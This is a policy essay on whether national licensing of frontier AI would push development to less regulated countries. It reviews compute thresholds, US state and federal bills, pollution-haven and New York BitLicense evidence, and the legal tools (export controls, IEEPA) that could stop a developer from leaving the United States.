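# Does National Licensing of Frontier AI Push Development to Less Regulated Countries?

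## The claim and the rules it concerns

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the few companies that build them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Since 2023, governments have argued over whether to adopt licensing rules, which would require these companies to get official permission before they train a new model or release it.

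The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. Political support for AI regulation then weakened. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a far-reaching state bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the second Trump administration set out to remove AI rules. Senator Adam Schiff brought licensing back before Congress on 3 December 2026, when he introduced the MONITOR Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI. Targeted News Service carried the release announcing it.

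Opponents of licensing argue that AI development can move, so a country that licenses it will lose it to China, the Gulf states or companies' offshore subsidiaries. This claim has three parts: licensing causes some frontier development to leave the country, that development goes somewhere with weaker rules, and enough of it leaves to defeat the purpose of the licence. Any one of these can be false on its own. A company may build abroad because electricity is cheap there, and would have done so without a licensing requirement. It may move to a country whose rules are just as strict. Or one small laboratory may leave while the major developers stay.

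### Four outcomes that share a name

People who warn that development will "go abroad" may have any of four events in mind.

A company may relocate, as Manus, the maker of an AI agent, did in 2025 when it moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Or it may stay where it is and move only the training run, the computation that produces a model. Chinese developers have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they can use Nvidia chips that American export rules keep out of China.

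A company can also stay where it is but withhold its product from the country with the rules, or release it there late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't offer it in the European Union until July. Finally, displacement occurs when foreign developers gain on domestic ones even though no company, chip or engineer has moved. For example, an American laboratory might wait six months for a permit while its customers sign up with Alibaba. Clear real cases are hard to find because a rival's gains always have several possible causes.

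Evidence for one of these events is poor evidence for the others. Europeans got Bard two months late, but no research moved as a result. A new data centre in Abu Dhabi might be used for a relocated training run, or it might serve finished models to local customers. Chinese models could gain market share without any developer moving. Ruling out one outcome can even make another more likely. If frontier developers cannot leave, relocation is a weak objection to licensing, but displacement becomes a more serious one, because the developers must then bear whatever delay the licence causes.

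Relocation and foreign competition also call for different remedies. A country can respond to relocation by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, but this doesn't stop a foreign rival from winning customers in third countries.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A frontier training run needs a large number of specialised chips in one place or a few linked places, enough electricity to run and cool them for months, the money for both, and staff who know how to keep the run from failing. Legislators have found the amount of computation easiest to write into law. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Policy papers sometimes mistakenly expand the abbreviation as operations "per second", which measures speed, whereas the statutes count the total number of operations.

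A run's total computation is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times its length in seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a run achieves 40 percent of that, 29,000 chips working for 100 days perform about 10²⁶ operations. The chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including their servers and cooling, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

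A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under the Act's heavier duties, from 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more that exceed only the EU threshold. These are outside estimates, and newer models will have raised both numbers.

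The threshold is only a proxy for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it is becoming a worse one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which improved by using more computation on each question after training. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used too little training computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. They also list questions that a statute must settle before anyone can calculate a model's training computation, such as whether to include the computation that generates artificial training data and whether a run that crashes and restarts counts twice. California's law answers part of this by adding the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

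The weakness of the proxy matters to the argument about moving abroad because a developer who wants to avoid a threshold may be able to redesign a training run to stay under it, which is much easier than moving a company to Dubai. The European AI Office can respond by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

### Permission, disclosure and the power to stop

A developer that needs a licence may not proceed until an official agrees, so the project stops if the regulator delays or does not respond. A duty to publish or report may be expensive to meet, but it lets the developer proceed on its own schedule. The state can punish the developer afterwards for a missing document or a late report.

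A power to intervene falls between these, because the developer needs no approval to begin but an official may order it to stop. How much such a power resembles a licence depends on how often officials use it and whether they must first show an emergency. Similarly, an outside audit can simply inform the public, or it can be a condition of release.

The incentive to move also depends on whether the licence covers training or release. A developer needs a training licence before it has a model, and might hope to avoid it by training in another country. A release licence applies when the finished model is about to be offered to customers, so moving the chips may achieve nothing.

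### Three facts a law can attach to

A threshold determines which developers or models are big enough for a law to cover. Lawmakers separately choose what connects a developer or model to the country, which can be where the training happens, who the developer is, or where the model is sold.

Take an imaginary Californian company, Tern, with $3 billion in annual revenue. It rents a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and trains a model there with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above every threshold mentioned so far. Suppose the United States has a licensing law. Whether Tern needs a licence depends on how Congress wrote it, and on what else Tern does:

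| What Tern does | Law on training in the US | Law on US-based developers | Law on sale in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in the UAE, keeps its US headquarters, sells in the US | Does not apply | Applies | Applies |
| Trains in the UAE, keeps its US headquarters, uses the model only in-house | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Trains in the UAE, moves its headquarters there, sells in the US | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
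| Trains in the UAE, moves its headquarters there, sells only elsewhere | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A law that covers only the training site stops applying to Tern once it contracts to train in a data centre abroad. A law on developers applies until the company itself leaves. After that, its reach depends largely on how it is drafted, for instance on whether a US parent is responsible for a foreign subsidiary. A law on sales sets a condition for market access, so Tern can escape it only by giving up American customers. But such a law doesn't cover internal use, and a laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it to anyone.

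Real laws mix these kinds of rules. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. China's rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research that never reaches that public. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a large enough model, without specifying where, and includes affiliates' revenue in the test for a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it applied to both training and use.

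Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the company than the model, for example on the company's total yearly spending on AI research. Companies would then find it harder to avoid coverage by redesigning one training run. This approach raises the question of whether money spent abroad counts. The July text of one federal proposal, the Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly answered it by counting AI development spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". That wording covers at least some spending across borders, though lawyers could still argue over whether it covers a foreign subsidiary that pays foreign staff with foreign money.

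### The rules in December 2026

The table lists eight sets of rules, three of which are still proposals. "Prior permission" means a developer must wait for an official's approval.

| Rule | Status | Covers | Main duties | Prior permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Models on the EU market; heavier duties from 10²⁵ FLOP or by designation | Documentation and copyright policy; at the top tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No |
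| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same compute and revenue tests | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No, though large developers must register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties for large ones | Safety framework, incident reports, outside audits from 2028 | No |
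| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, revised since July 2026 | Frontier developers, in tiers | Review by outside verification organisations | No, but government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill, introduced 3 December 2026 | Advanced AI models | Outside verification, government approval | Yes, for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft, December 2026 | Frontier developers | Government testing and binding safety standards | No general licence; testing before deployment, with a power to block release |
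| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Content rules; security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | In effect yes, for public launch of those services |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California's law uses its $500 million revenue test only to define a "large frontier developer". A company with less revenue that crosses the compute threshold still has some duties, although summaries often state that the law leaves out every developer below $500 million.

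None of the frontier AI laws in force in the EU or the American states creates a licensing regime, which weakens warnings that existing "licensing" has already driven companies away. Among the federal proposals, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, single out MONITOR as a full licensing regime, because a developer would need approval before each release of an advanced model. They judge FRONTIER the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

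FRONTIER contains the word "licensing", but in the July version the licences went to the outside organisations that check developers, not to the models, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. The same version also provided for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

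The table omits the voluntary US federal review of new models that followed an executive order of June 2026, because *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the administration had not published the arrangement as of October. The Center for American Progress calls the review licensing in all but name.

Chinese law provides for assessment and filing, but in practice the regulator must accept the filing before a company can launch a service to the public. A Chinese laboratory does not need this clearance to train a model.

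None of the three American proposals would make a developer obtain a licence before starting a training run, either. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to regulating training itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to build them, such as computing power. Such a limit could slow a training run even though the run needed no licence. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

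## The argument that strict licensing drives development abroad

Getting a licence takes money and, more importantly, time. Opponents of licensing expect developers to look for a country that doesn't require one, and they think frontier AI development is easy to move. A finished model is a file that can cross a border in hours. Engineers can take jobs in other countries, and cloud companies rent out computing power on several continents. Some governments offer cheap power and light rules to attract AI companies. Because the leading developers are racing each other, even a small saving of money or time could justify a move.

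The argument works only if these premises hold for the same activity at the same time. If a developer can move its model abroad but not the chips used to train it, a licence requirement for training still constrains the developer.

### What OpenAI told two governments

OpenAI gave one of the most direct accounts of how a developer chooses where to train models during a dispute about copyright. In December 2024 the British government consulted on how copyright law should treat AI training, with options ranging from requiring a copyright holder's permission in every case to a broad exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI told ministers that developers decide where to train on the basis of "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that expensive compliance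 requirements "will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere".

The submission also argues that companies want to know the law before they build a data centre, because it ties up capital for years. OpenAI credited American copyright exceptions with making possible Stargate, its plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States. It predicted that "talent will concentrate where AI development and model training take place." On this account, a country can lose its AI industry even if no company leaves, because companies build their next data centres elsewhere.

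OpenAI's history only partly fits this. In 2023 the company chose London for its first foreign office, partly for the research and engineering talent there, although Britain's data-mining exception covered only non-commercial research. OpenAI was evidently willing to employ researchers in a country whose law it considered unhelpful for training.

OpenAI also opposed any attempt to apply British copyright rules to models trained abroad, which it said would infringe other countries' sovereignty. Applying the rules this way would have removed one reason for the move abroad that the company warned about.

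The government shared some of the worry. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it conceded in its consultation that requiring permission in every case would probably make Britain "significantly less competitive" than the EU or the United States. The think tank Onward points out that even Stability AI, a London company, has said it trains its models entirely outside the UK. This fits OpenAI's account, but cheaper electricity or a good contract with an American cloud provider could also explain the choice.

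OpenAI's better-known warning about "regulatory arbitrage" concerns displacement rather than relocation, although the phrase normally means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed among China's advantages its "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". Lehane reasoned that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they burden only the American side. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law professor's attack on the case for deregulation, reads the letter as predicting that development will go to places with minimal oversight, but Lehane doesn't predict that in the passage.

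OpenAI has since changed its position on regulation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements that avoid "driving innovation overseas". Lehane still said that "Models, research, and technical expertise move globally", but now used this to argue for compatible international standards. If several countries adopt similar rules, a developer gains less by moving between them.

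### The comparison with offshore finance

Nussbaum (2023) made the relocation argument before these submissions did, comparing AI in *Offshore* with the industry that hides money from tax authorities. In Nussbaum's example, a company wants to produce election disinformation that its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from an Irish firm, in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum also compared AI with shipping. Owners register ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid safety and labour rules, even though ships are enormous and easy to track. Nussbaum reasoned that governments would find software even harder to regulate.

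But registering a ship in Panama changes little except paperwork, and the ship keeps sailing between the same ports. American companies do something similar when they reincorporate in another state. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* describes how Delaware made leaving easier by requiring a simple majority of shareholders instead of unanimity, and how Tesla and SpaceX then reincorporated in Texas. Reincorporating doesn't require engineers to relocate. It helps a developer only if the licensing law depends on where the company is registered, and legislators can avoid writing the law that way.

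Nussbaum also conceded that in 2023 the most effective AI systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose from behaving irresponsibly. The offshore comparison therefore fits small, disreputable operators better than the handful of frontier developers that a licensing law would cover.

Claims that people and capital will move abroad are more common than claims about shell companies, but the evidence for them is thin. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, a paper from the trade association ACT, predicts that "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions" if the United States copies European rules, but it is about competition law. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British organisation for technology start-ups, in which 43 percent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so. Tech Nation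 also linked the problem to shortages of specialist staff and of capital for growing companies, which would persist even if Britain had no AI rules.

### Supporters of licensing raised the problem themselves

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out how a government might license frontier models, before the EU had adopted its AI Act or any American state had passed a frontier AI law. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper described licensing as justified only for the highest-risk AI activities. It listed "regulatory flight" among the uncertainties in its proposal, because a licensing regime "could prove counterproductive if it incentivises AI companies to move their activities".

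One suggested remedy is to regulate which models people in a country can use, wherever the developer trained them. Few people will move abroad to use a different model, and developers want to sell to those who stay. A large market's rules could therefore change how developers behave in other countries, as rules in California and the EU have done for makers of other products.

This remedy works best for a licence to release a model. But Anderljung and colleagues thought that a release licence might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer can use an unreleased model internally or to create intellectual property that it sells in some other form. They therefore considered a licence for development as well. A development licence would cover these risks, but a developer could avoid it more easily than a release licence by training abroad.

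### A game between governments and companies

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the problem as a three-step game. They set it out in words, without equations or estimates, so it identifies the choices companies can make but not how often they make each one.

The government first decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it usually regulates only conduct on its own territory, where enforcement is easiest because it has police, staff and information there.

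Companies respond by complying, withdrawing from the market or evading the rule. In this model, a company evades a rule when it moves an activity to a country with lighter rules and still hopes to sell to customers in the first country. Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on how onerous the rule is and how much evasion costs. Evasion is harder for a carmaker, which must still bring its cars through a port where officials can seize them, than for a digital service, which reaches its customers over the internet.

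Google Books is the clearest example that Lancieri and colleagues give. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence and won in court on that basis. Europeans could use the service, but EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it took place in the United States. Lancieri and colleagues compare the scanning to training a model and the display of snippets to deploying it. A developer that trains a model abroad and sells it at home would be using the same strategy.

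In the third step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they store it. American and European competition authorities likewise began to pursue cartels that raise domestic prices, even if the members made their agreement abroad.

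A company can anticipate this response. Moving is expensive, and the company gains little if the government extends the law to cover it a year later. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare" partly for that reason. The rarity of evasion is weak evidence that companies don't mind the rules, since some might move if they expected the government not to respond.

A country has more trouble preventing companies from evading its rules when other governments help them. A country with light rules gains jobs and exports while customers elsewhere bear some of the harm, so a company can offer it a share of the gains from evasion. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, then had a reason to keep them happy, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. If many governments extend their laws abroad, companies face conflicting duties and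 may have to build separate products for separate markets, which is one reason governments don't extend every law.

For AI, the low-regulation country may be the United States. In a ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded earlier AI safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there. This complicates the argument that a federal licence would drive developers out of the United States. Developers who left because of the licence would need a country that had lighter rules and also offered enough of what brought them to the United States.

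### What happened to polluting industries

Economists have spent decades testing a similar claim about factories, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that dirty industry moves from countries with strict environmental rules to countries with lax ones. Early studies compared places at a single moment and mostly found little effect. But regions with a lot of heavy industry have more pollution, and so more reason to adopt strict rules, which can make it look as if strict rules attract factories. Later studies that followed the same industries or companies over time did find an effect.

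In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied 130 American manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the increase they attributed to regulation equalled 10 percent of the total growth in trade over the period. This increase can include both American companies moving their factories abroad and foreign rivals winning their customers, because trade figures don't distinguish between the two.

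*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010), which followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, comes closer to measuring relocation. The Clean Air Act set stricter rules for plants in counties with dirty air, so otherwise similar companies faced different amounts of regulation. The law led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These companies did not especially favour developing countries, where one would expect the laxest rules.

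Moves within a country can be larger. Greenstone (2002) used the same differences between counties and about 1.75 million observations of individual plants. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to cleaner American counties, so the number may overstate the national loss. The finding is a stronger warning for a single state that wants to regulate the site of training than for a national government.

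*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) examines why the international effects are modest. Pollution control was a small part of total costs in most industries, and the industries that spent most on it tended to be the hardest to move. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which Abiri cites, also concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

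These studies suggest that strict rules push some of a regulated industry's activity abroad, but not all of it. The companies Hanna studied remained American while expanding abroad. A frontier developer could similarly keep its headquarters at home and place some training runs in another country.

### New York's virtual-currency licence

A licence requirement can stop a business from operating at all, while a pollution standard usually raises its operating costs. In June 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services began to require a licence, soon nicknamed the BitLicense, for companies that stored, exchanged or transmitted virtual currency in the state or for its residents. An application cost $5,000, and successful applicants had to meet rules on capital, cybersecurity, record-keeping and money laundering. Existing companies had until August to apply.

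That August at least ten companies announced that they would stop doing business in New York, and the *New York Business Journal* called it the "Great Bitcoin Exodus". Most of this exodus consisted of companies ending service to New Yorkers rather than moving out of the state. For example, the exchange Kraken had its headquarters in San Francisco and the exchange Bitfinex operated from Hong Kong, and both kept serving customers elsewhere.

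Other companies accepted the licence. The payments company Circle received the first in September 2015, followed by a subsidiary of Ripple in 2016 and Coinbase, a large exchange, in January 2017. Two more exchanges, itBit and Gemini, operated in New York under trust company charters instead. Three licences in about eighteen months was slow for a young industry, and the wait probably mattered more to applicants than the $5,000 fee.

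The rule covered anyone who served New Yorkers, so a company gained nothing by moving out of the state. But New Yorkers made up only about 6 percent of the American population, and a small exchange could drop them and still serve the rest of the country.

The episode is a single case with nothing to compare it to. Bitcoin had lost about three quarters of its value since late 2013, and some of the companies that left might have closed or shrunk anyway. Still, the episode casts some doubt on a common defense of regulation, that clear rules attract business. Abiri cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in digital assets. New York's rules were much clearer in 2015 than most other states' rules, and at least ten companies still preferred to avoid them.

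### Where frontier AI differs

A frontier model is far easier to ship than steel. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer can serve customers on another continent without paying freight or passing customs. A training run lasts months, and the developer can do the next one in another data centre if it can find one with enough chips. In both respects frontier AI resembles a virtual-currency exchange more than a cement works, so the pollution studies may understate how readily training would move.

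These studies may also understate the pressure to move, because they mostly measure the effect of higher costs. A developer waiting for a licence could lose its lead, which may be worth far more than any fee. Averages over 130 industries are a poor guide to a field with five to ten American companies. If one left, the country could lose a tenth or more of its frontier developers.

Frontier AI development is harder to move abroad than a cryptocurrency exchange, which can run on ordinary rented servers. Few places have the chips and power for a frontier training run, and the United States restricts where the chips may go. Existing data centres stay where they are, so a new licensing requirement would affect where future training happens sooner than it would empty those sites.

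It is harder to judge how mobile staff are. Frontier developers depend on a small number of experienced researchers, many of whom have families and other potential employers nearby, so a company that moves its headquarters may lose them to a rival. Inference Magazine expects this tie to location to weaken as AI systems take over more of the work, since AI agents, unlike people, can "hop between datacentres". Lehane reported in September 2026 that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Human researchers still matter a great deal, but estimates of how mobile a developer is may soon be out of date.

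The largest difference from New York is probably how many customers a company would lose by leaving. Kraken could give up New Yorkers at little cost, but an American frontier developer that left the United States market would lose its home customers, including businesses and government agencies. It also could not keep selling there unnoticed, because the leading developers are well known. A federal licence that covered every model sold in the country would therefore be much harder to escape than the BitLicense.

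## The argument that frontier developers cannot leave the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 blog post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that a company could not leave even if it were angry enough with Washington to accept losing its American customers. The president could stop it without asking Congress, and probably would.

The post discusses a hypothetical frontier developer that wants to escape American control altogether, perhaps because it objects to a restrictive federal law or fears a government that punishes companies it dislikes. To become independent, the developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad, not just its address. The most important intellectual property would be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model. If it kept renting servers from Amazon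 or Microsoft, officials could still put pressure on it through those suppliers.

### Export rules and a company's own chips

The Commerce Department uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control goods, software and technology that have both military and civilian uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exporting to include sending or carrying an item out of the country "in any manner", so a developer that flies its own servers to its own new data centre abroad is exporting them, even though it sells nothing.

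However, many exports subject to the Export Administration Regulations need no licence. For advanced AI chips, the requirement depends largely on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, removed a worldwide licence requirement that the government had never enforced. Licences are still required for a list of countries that includes China and the Gulf states, to which the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Canada and Britain are not on the list, so a developer could probably ship its chips to either country today without a licence. Redwood Research's argument therefore depends on the government changing the rules once it learns of the plan.

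The government can change these rules quickly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau filed the November rule on a Monday, put it into force that Thursday and invited comments afterwards. The rule also lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list. But the stated reason for listing the five new ones is the risk that chips will be diverted, which would be hard to claim about Canada. The rule exempts chips going to American-headquartered companies in those five countries, so a developer that moved its head office to Singapore would lose the exemption just when it needed to bring in its chips.

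Commerce can also act against one company privately by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, on the ground that the buyers might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. That ground would be a poor fit for a company moving to Toronto, and its lawyers would object.

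### Freezing money and transactions

The second tool is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the country. The *Presidential authorities* section of the U.S. Code then lets the president block bank transfers, exports and other dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". A new threat needs a new declaration, according to the text of the Act published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office.

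Suppose Tern, the imaginary Californian developer, wants to move to Toronto. It sets up a Canadian company, signs a lease there and plans to send $1 billion to pay for the new site. The Canadian company and the landlord both have an interest in the money, so the president could prohibit the transfer. If Tern sent the money anyway, the civil penalty could reach $2 billion, twice the value of the transaction, and the executives responsible could go to prison.

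Tern's bank would have little reason to help. The Act makes it unlawful to cause a violation or conspire in one, so the bank would risk prosecution if it let Tern's transfer through. The Act also protects anyone who obeys an order in good faith from being sued for doing so, which would cover a bank that froze the transfer.

IEEPA has limits that matter to a departing company. The president can freeze foreign-linked property but may confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack. The Act exempts ordinary travel transactions, including living expenses abroad, so it is a poor tool for keeping engineers in California. The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report on each use of the powers, but does not need its approval. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, note that some people doubt the oversight provisions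 are strong enough.

### Hiding the move, abandoning assets or leaving slowly

Redwood Research considers it close to impossible for a company to leave before anyone could stop it, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers get AI chips past export controls, but often in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions. Those chips sit in a small number of large data centres that officials could easily watch. Cloud providers, shippers and banks would face penalties for helping, so the company would have to do nearly all the work alone.

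The company could instead leave its chips and frozen money behind and start again. The post argues that it would then lose its place at the frontier unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would lose American investors and banks, along with any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. New chips would be hard to buy, even from factories in Asia, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software and Washington could threaten to cut them off. What the engineers remembered would probably not be enough to catch up with rivals who had kept their computers.

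How much a company would abandon by leaving depends on where its computing power is. The post relies on the fact that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States but, according to a footnote, lacks good estimates covering every frontier developer.

A slow departure is the hardest case for the argument. A company could put each new data centre abroad, hire there and let its American sites age. Since AI chips go out of date within a few years, the location of today's chips would matter less over time. The post predicts that the government would notice and object, and cites a Biden-era rule that would have made companies keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the Trump administration never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it. No single foreign data centre looks like a departure, so the government would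 have to decide when ordinary expansion had become one. It would still have power over the supply of new chips, which the company would need to stay at the frontier.

### Do export rules cover model weights?

The post states that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. This overstates current law on model weights. The Biden administration added certain weights to the export control list, but the November 2026 rule removed them, according to Morrison Foerster. The government would have to impose a new control before it could punish a company for moving them abroad.

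The US government could probably use export controls to stop a developer from moving its model weights abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, even if letting them use a model over the internet is not.

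Such a control would also hurt the developer's work at home. The law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A licence requirement for weights could therefore keep a laboratory's foreign researchers away from its models. Rozenshtein warns that this would make it very difficult for American developers to secure foreign talent. The government has shown that it will take this risk, since its June 2026 order cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models covered the company's own staff. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the government later lifted the order.

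IEEPA is a weaker basis for controlling weights. The Act does not let the president restrict exports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format, and a company could argue that weights qualify because they are a file of numbers. It could also claim that the restriction violates its right to free speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

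A more practical problem is that a company could copy its weights abroad before any control existed, which would break no export rule. Copying takes hours, and developers that serve customers from foreign data centres already keep copies there. Redwood Research answers that a highly capable model appearing abroad without a long training run would look suspicious, but suspicion matters only if the transfer was illegal. The better answer is that weights lose their value quickly. Rivals could soon overtake a company that had its latest model but no chips to train the next one.

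### A foreign head office with American data centres

A developer could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres from American cloud companies, so it would not have to ship any chips. Redwood Research does not count this as a real departure, because the US government could still regulate the company through its suppliers.

That is a good answer if the company wants independence, but it may only want to avoid a licence. If the licensing law covered only developers based in the United States, a foreign head office might be enough, regardless of who owned the servers. The president would then have to block the change of headquarters itself, or Congress would have to write the law more broadly.

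The president would have a strong legal position here, because a foreign head office would bring more of the company under IEEPA. As long as Tern is American-owned, its payments to its Californian staff involve little foreign interest. Once a Canadian parent owns Tern, every account and server Tern has in the United States is property in which a foreign national has an interest. The parent would also count as a foreign person under the export rules, so if the government put export controls on model weights, Tern would need permission to share its model with the parent.

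Export rules would be less useful for cutting off the company's access to rented computers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The House passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend the controls to remote access. The Treasury, however, already uses IEEPA to bar some cloud services to Russia, and it could try the same against a developer that had left.

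### Would a government that sells chips to China act?

The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about exports of AI chips, including to China. A government willing to let its main rival buy the hardware might not care much where a company has its head office.

Redwood Research replies that Nvidia's foreign sales benefit the United States in ways that a developer's departure would not. The sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue, and officials can defend them as a way to make other countries depend on American technology. Officials can also tighten chip sales later, but they would find it hard to make a company come back.

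The post predicts a fierce public reaction to a frontier developer leaving, as if Lockheed Martin had announced a move to Canada, and notes that the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025. Moving to an allied country might not put a developer beyond the reach of US pressure. The United States has pressed allies before, for instance by threatening them over chip controls on China and by using sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

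These are reasons to expect action against a dramatic exit by a leading laboratory. They apply less to a quiet move to an allied country by a company that kept most of its staff in California. A president who disliked the licensing law might sympathise with a company trying to escape it, and neither statute would require the president to intervene.

### Would the courts allow it?

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Redwood Research considers the ruling largely irrelevant because tariffs are taxes, whereas a departing company would face a prohibition. The opinion supports this reading. IEEPA's list of powers includes "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and the Court described these as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer sending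 its money and machines abroad fits the second description well.

The company could appeal to the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before accepting a government action of enormous economic or political importance. Three justices applied the doctrine to the tariffs and wrote that emergency laws are not exempt. Of the other six, three found the doctrine unnecessary and three thought the Act allowed even tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The company would need more than the three justices who applied the doctrine, and the words of the statute favour the government in its case.

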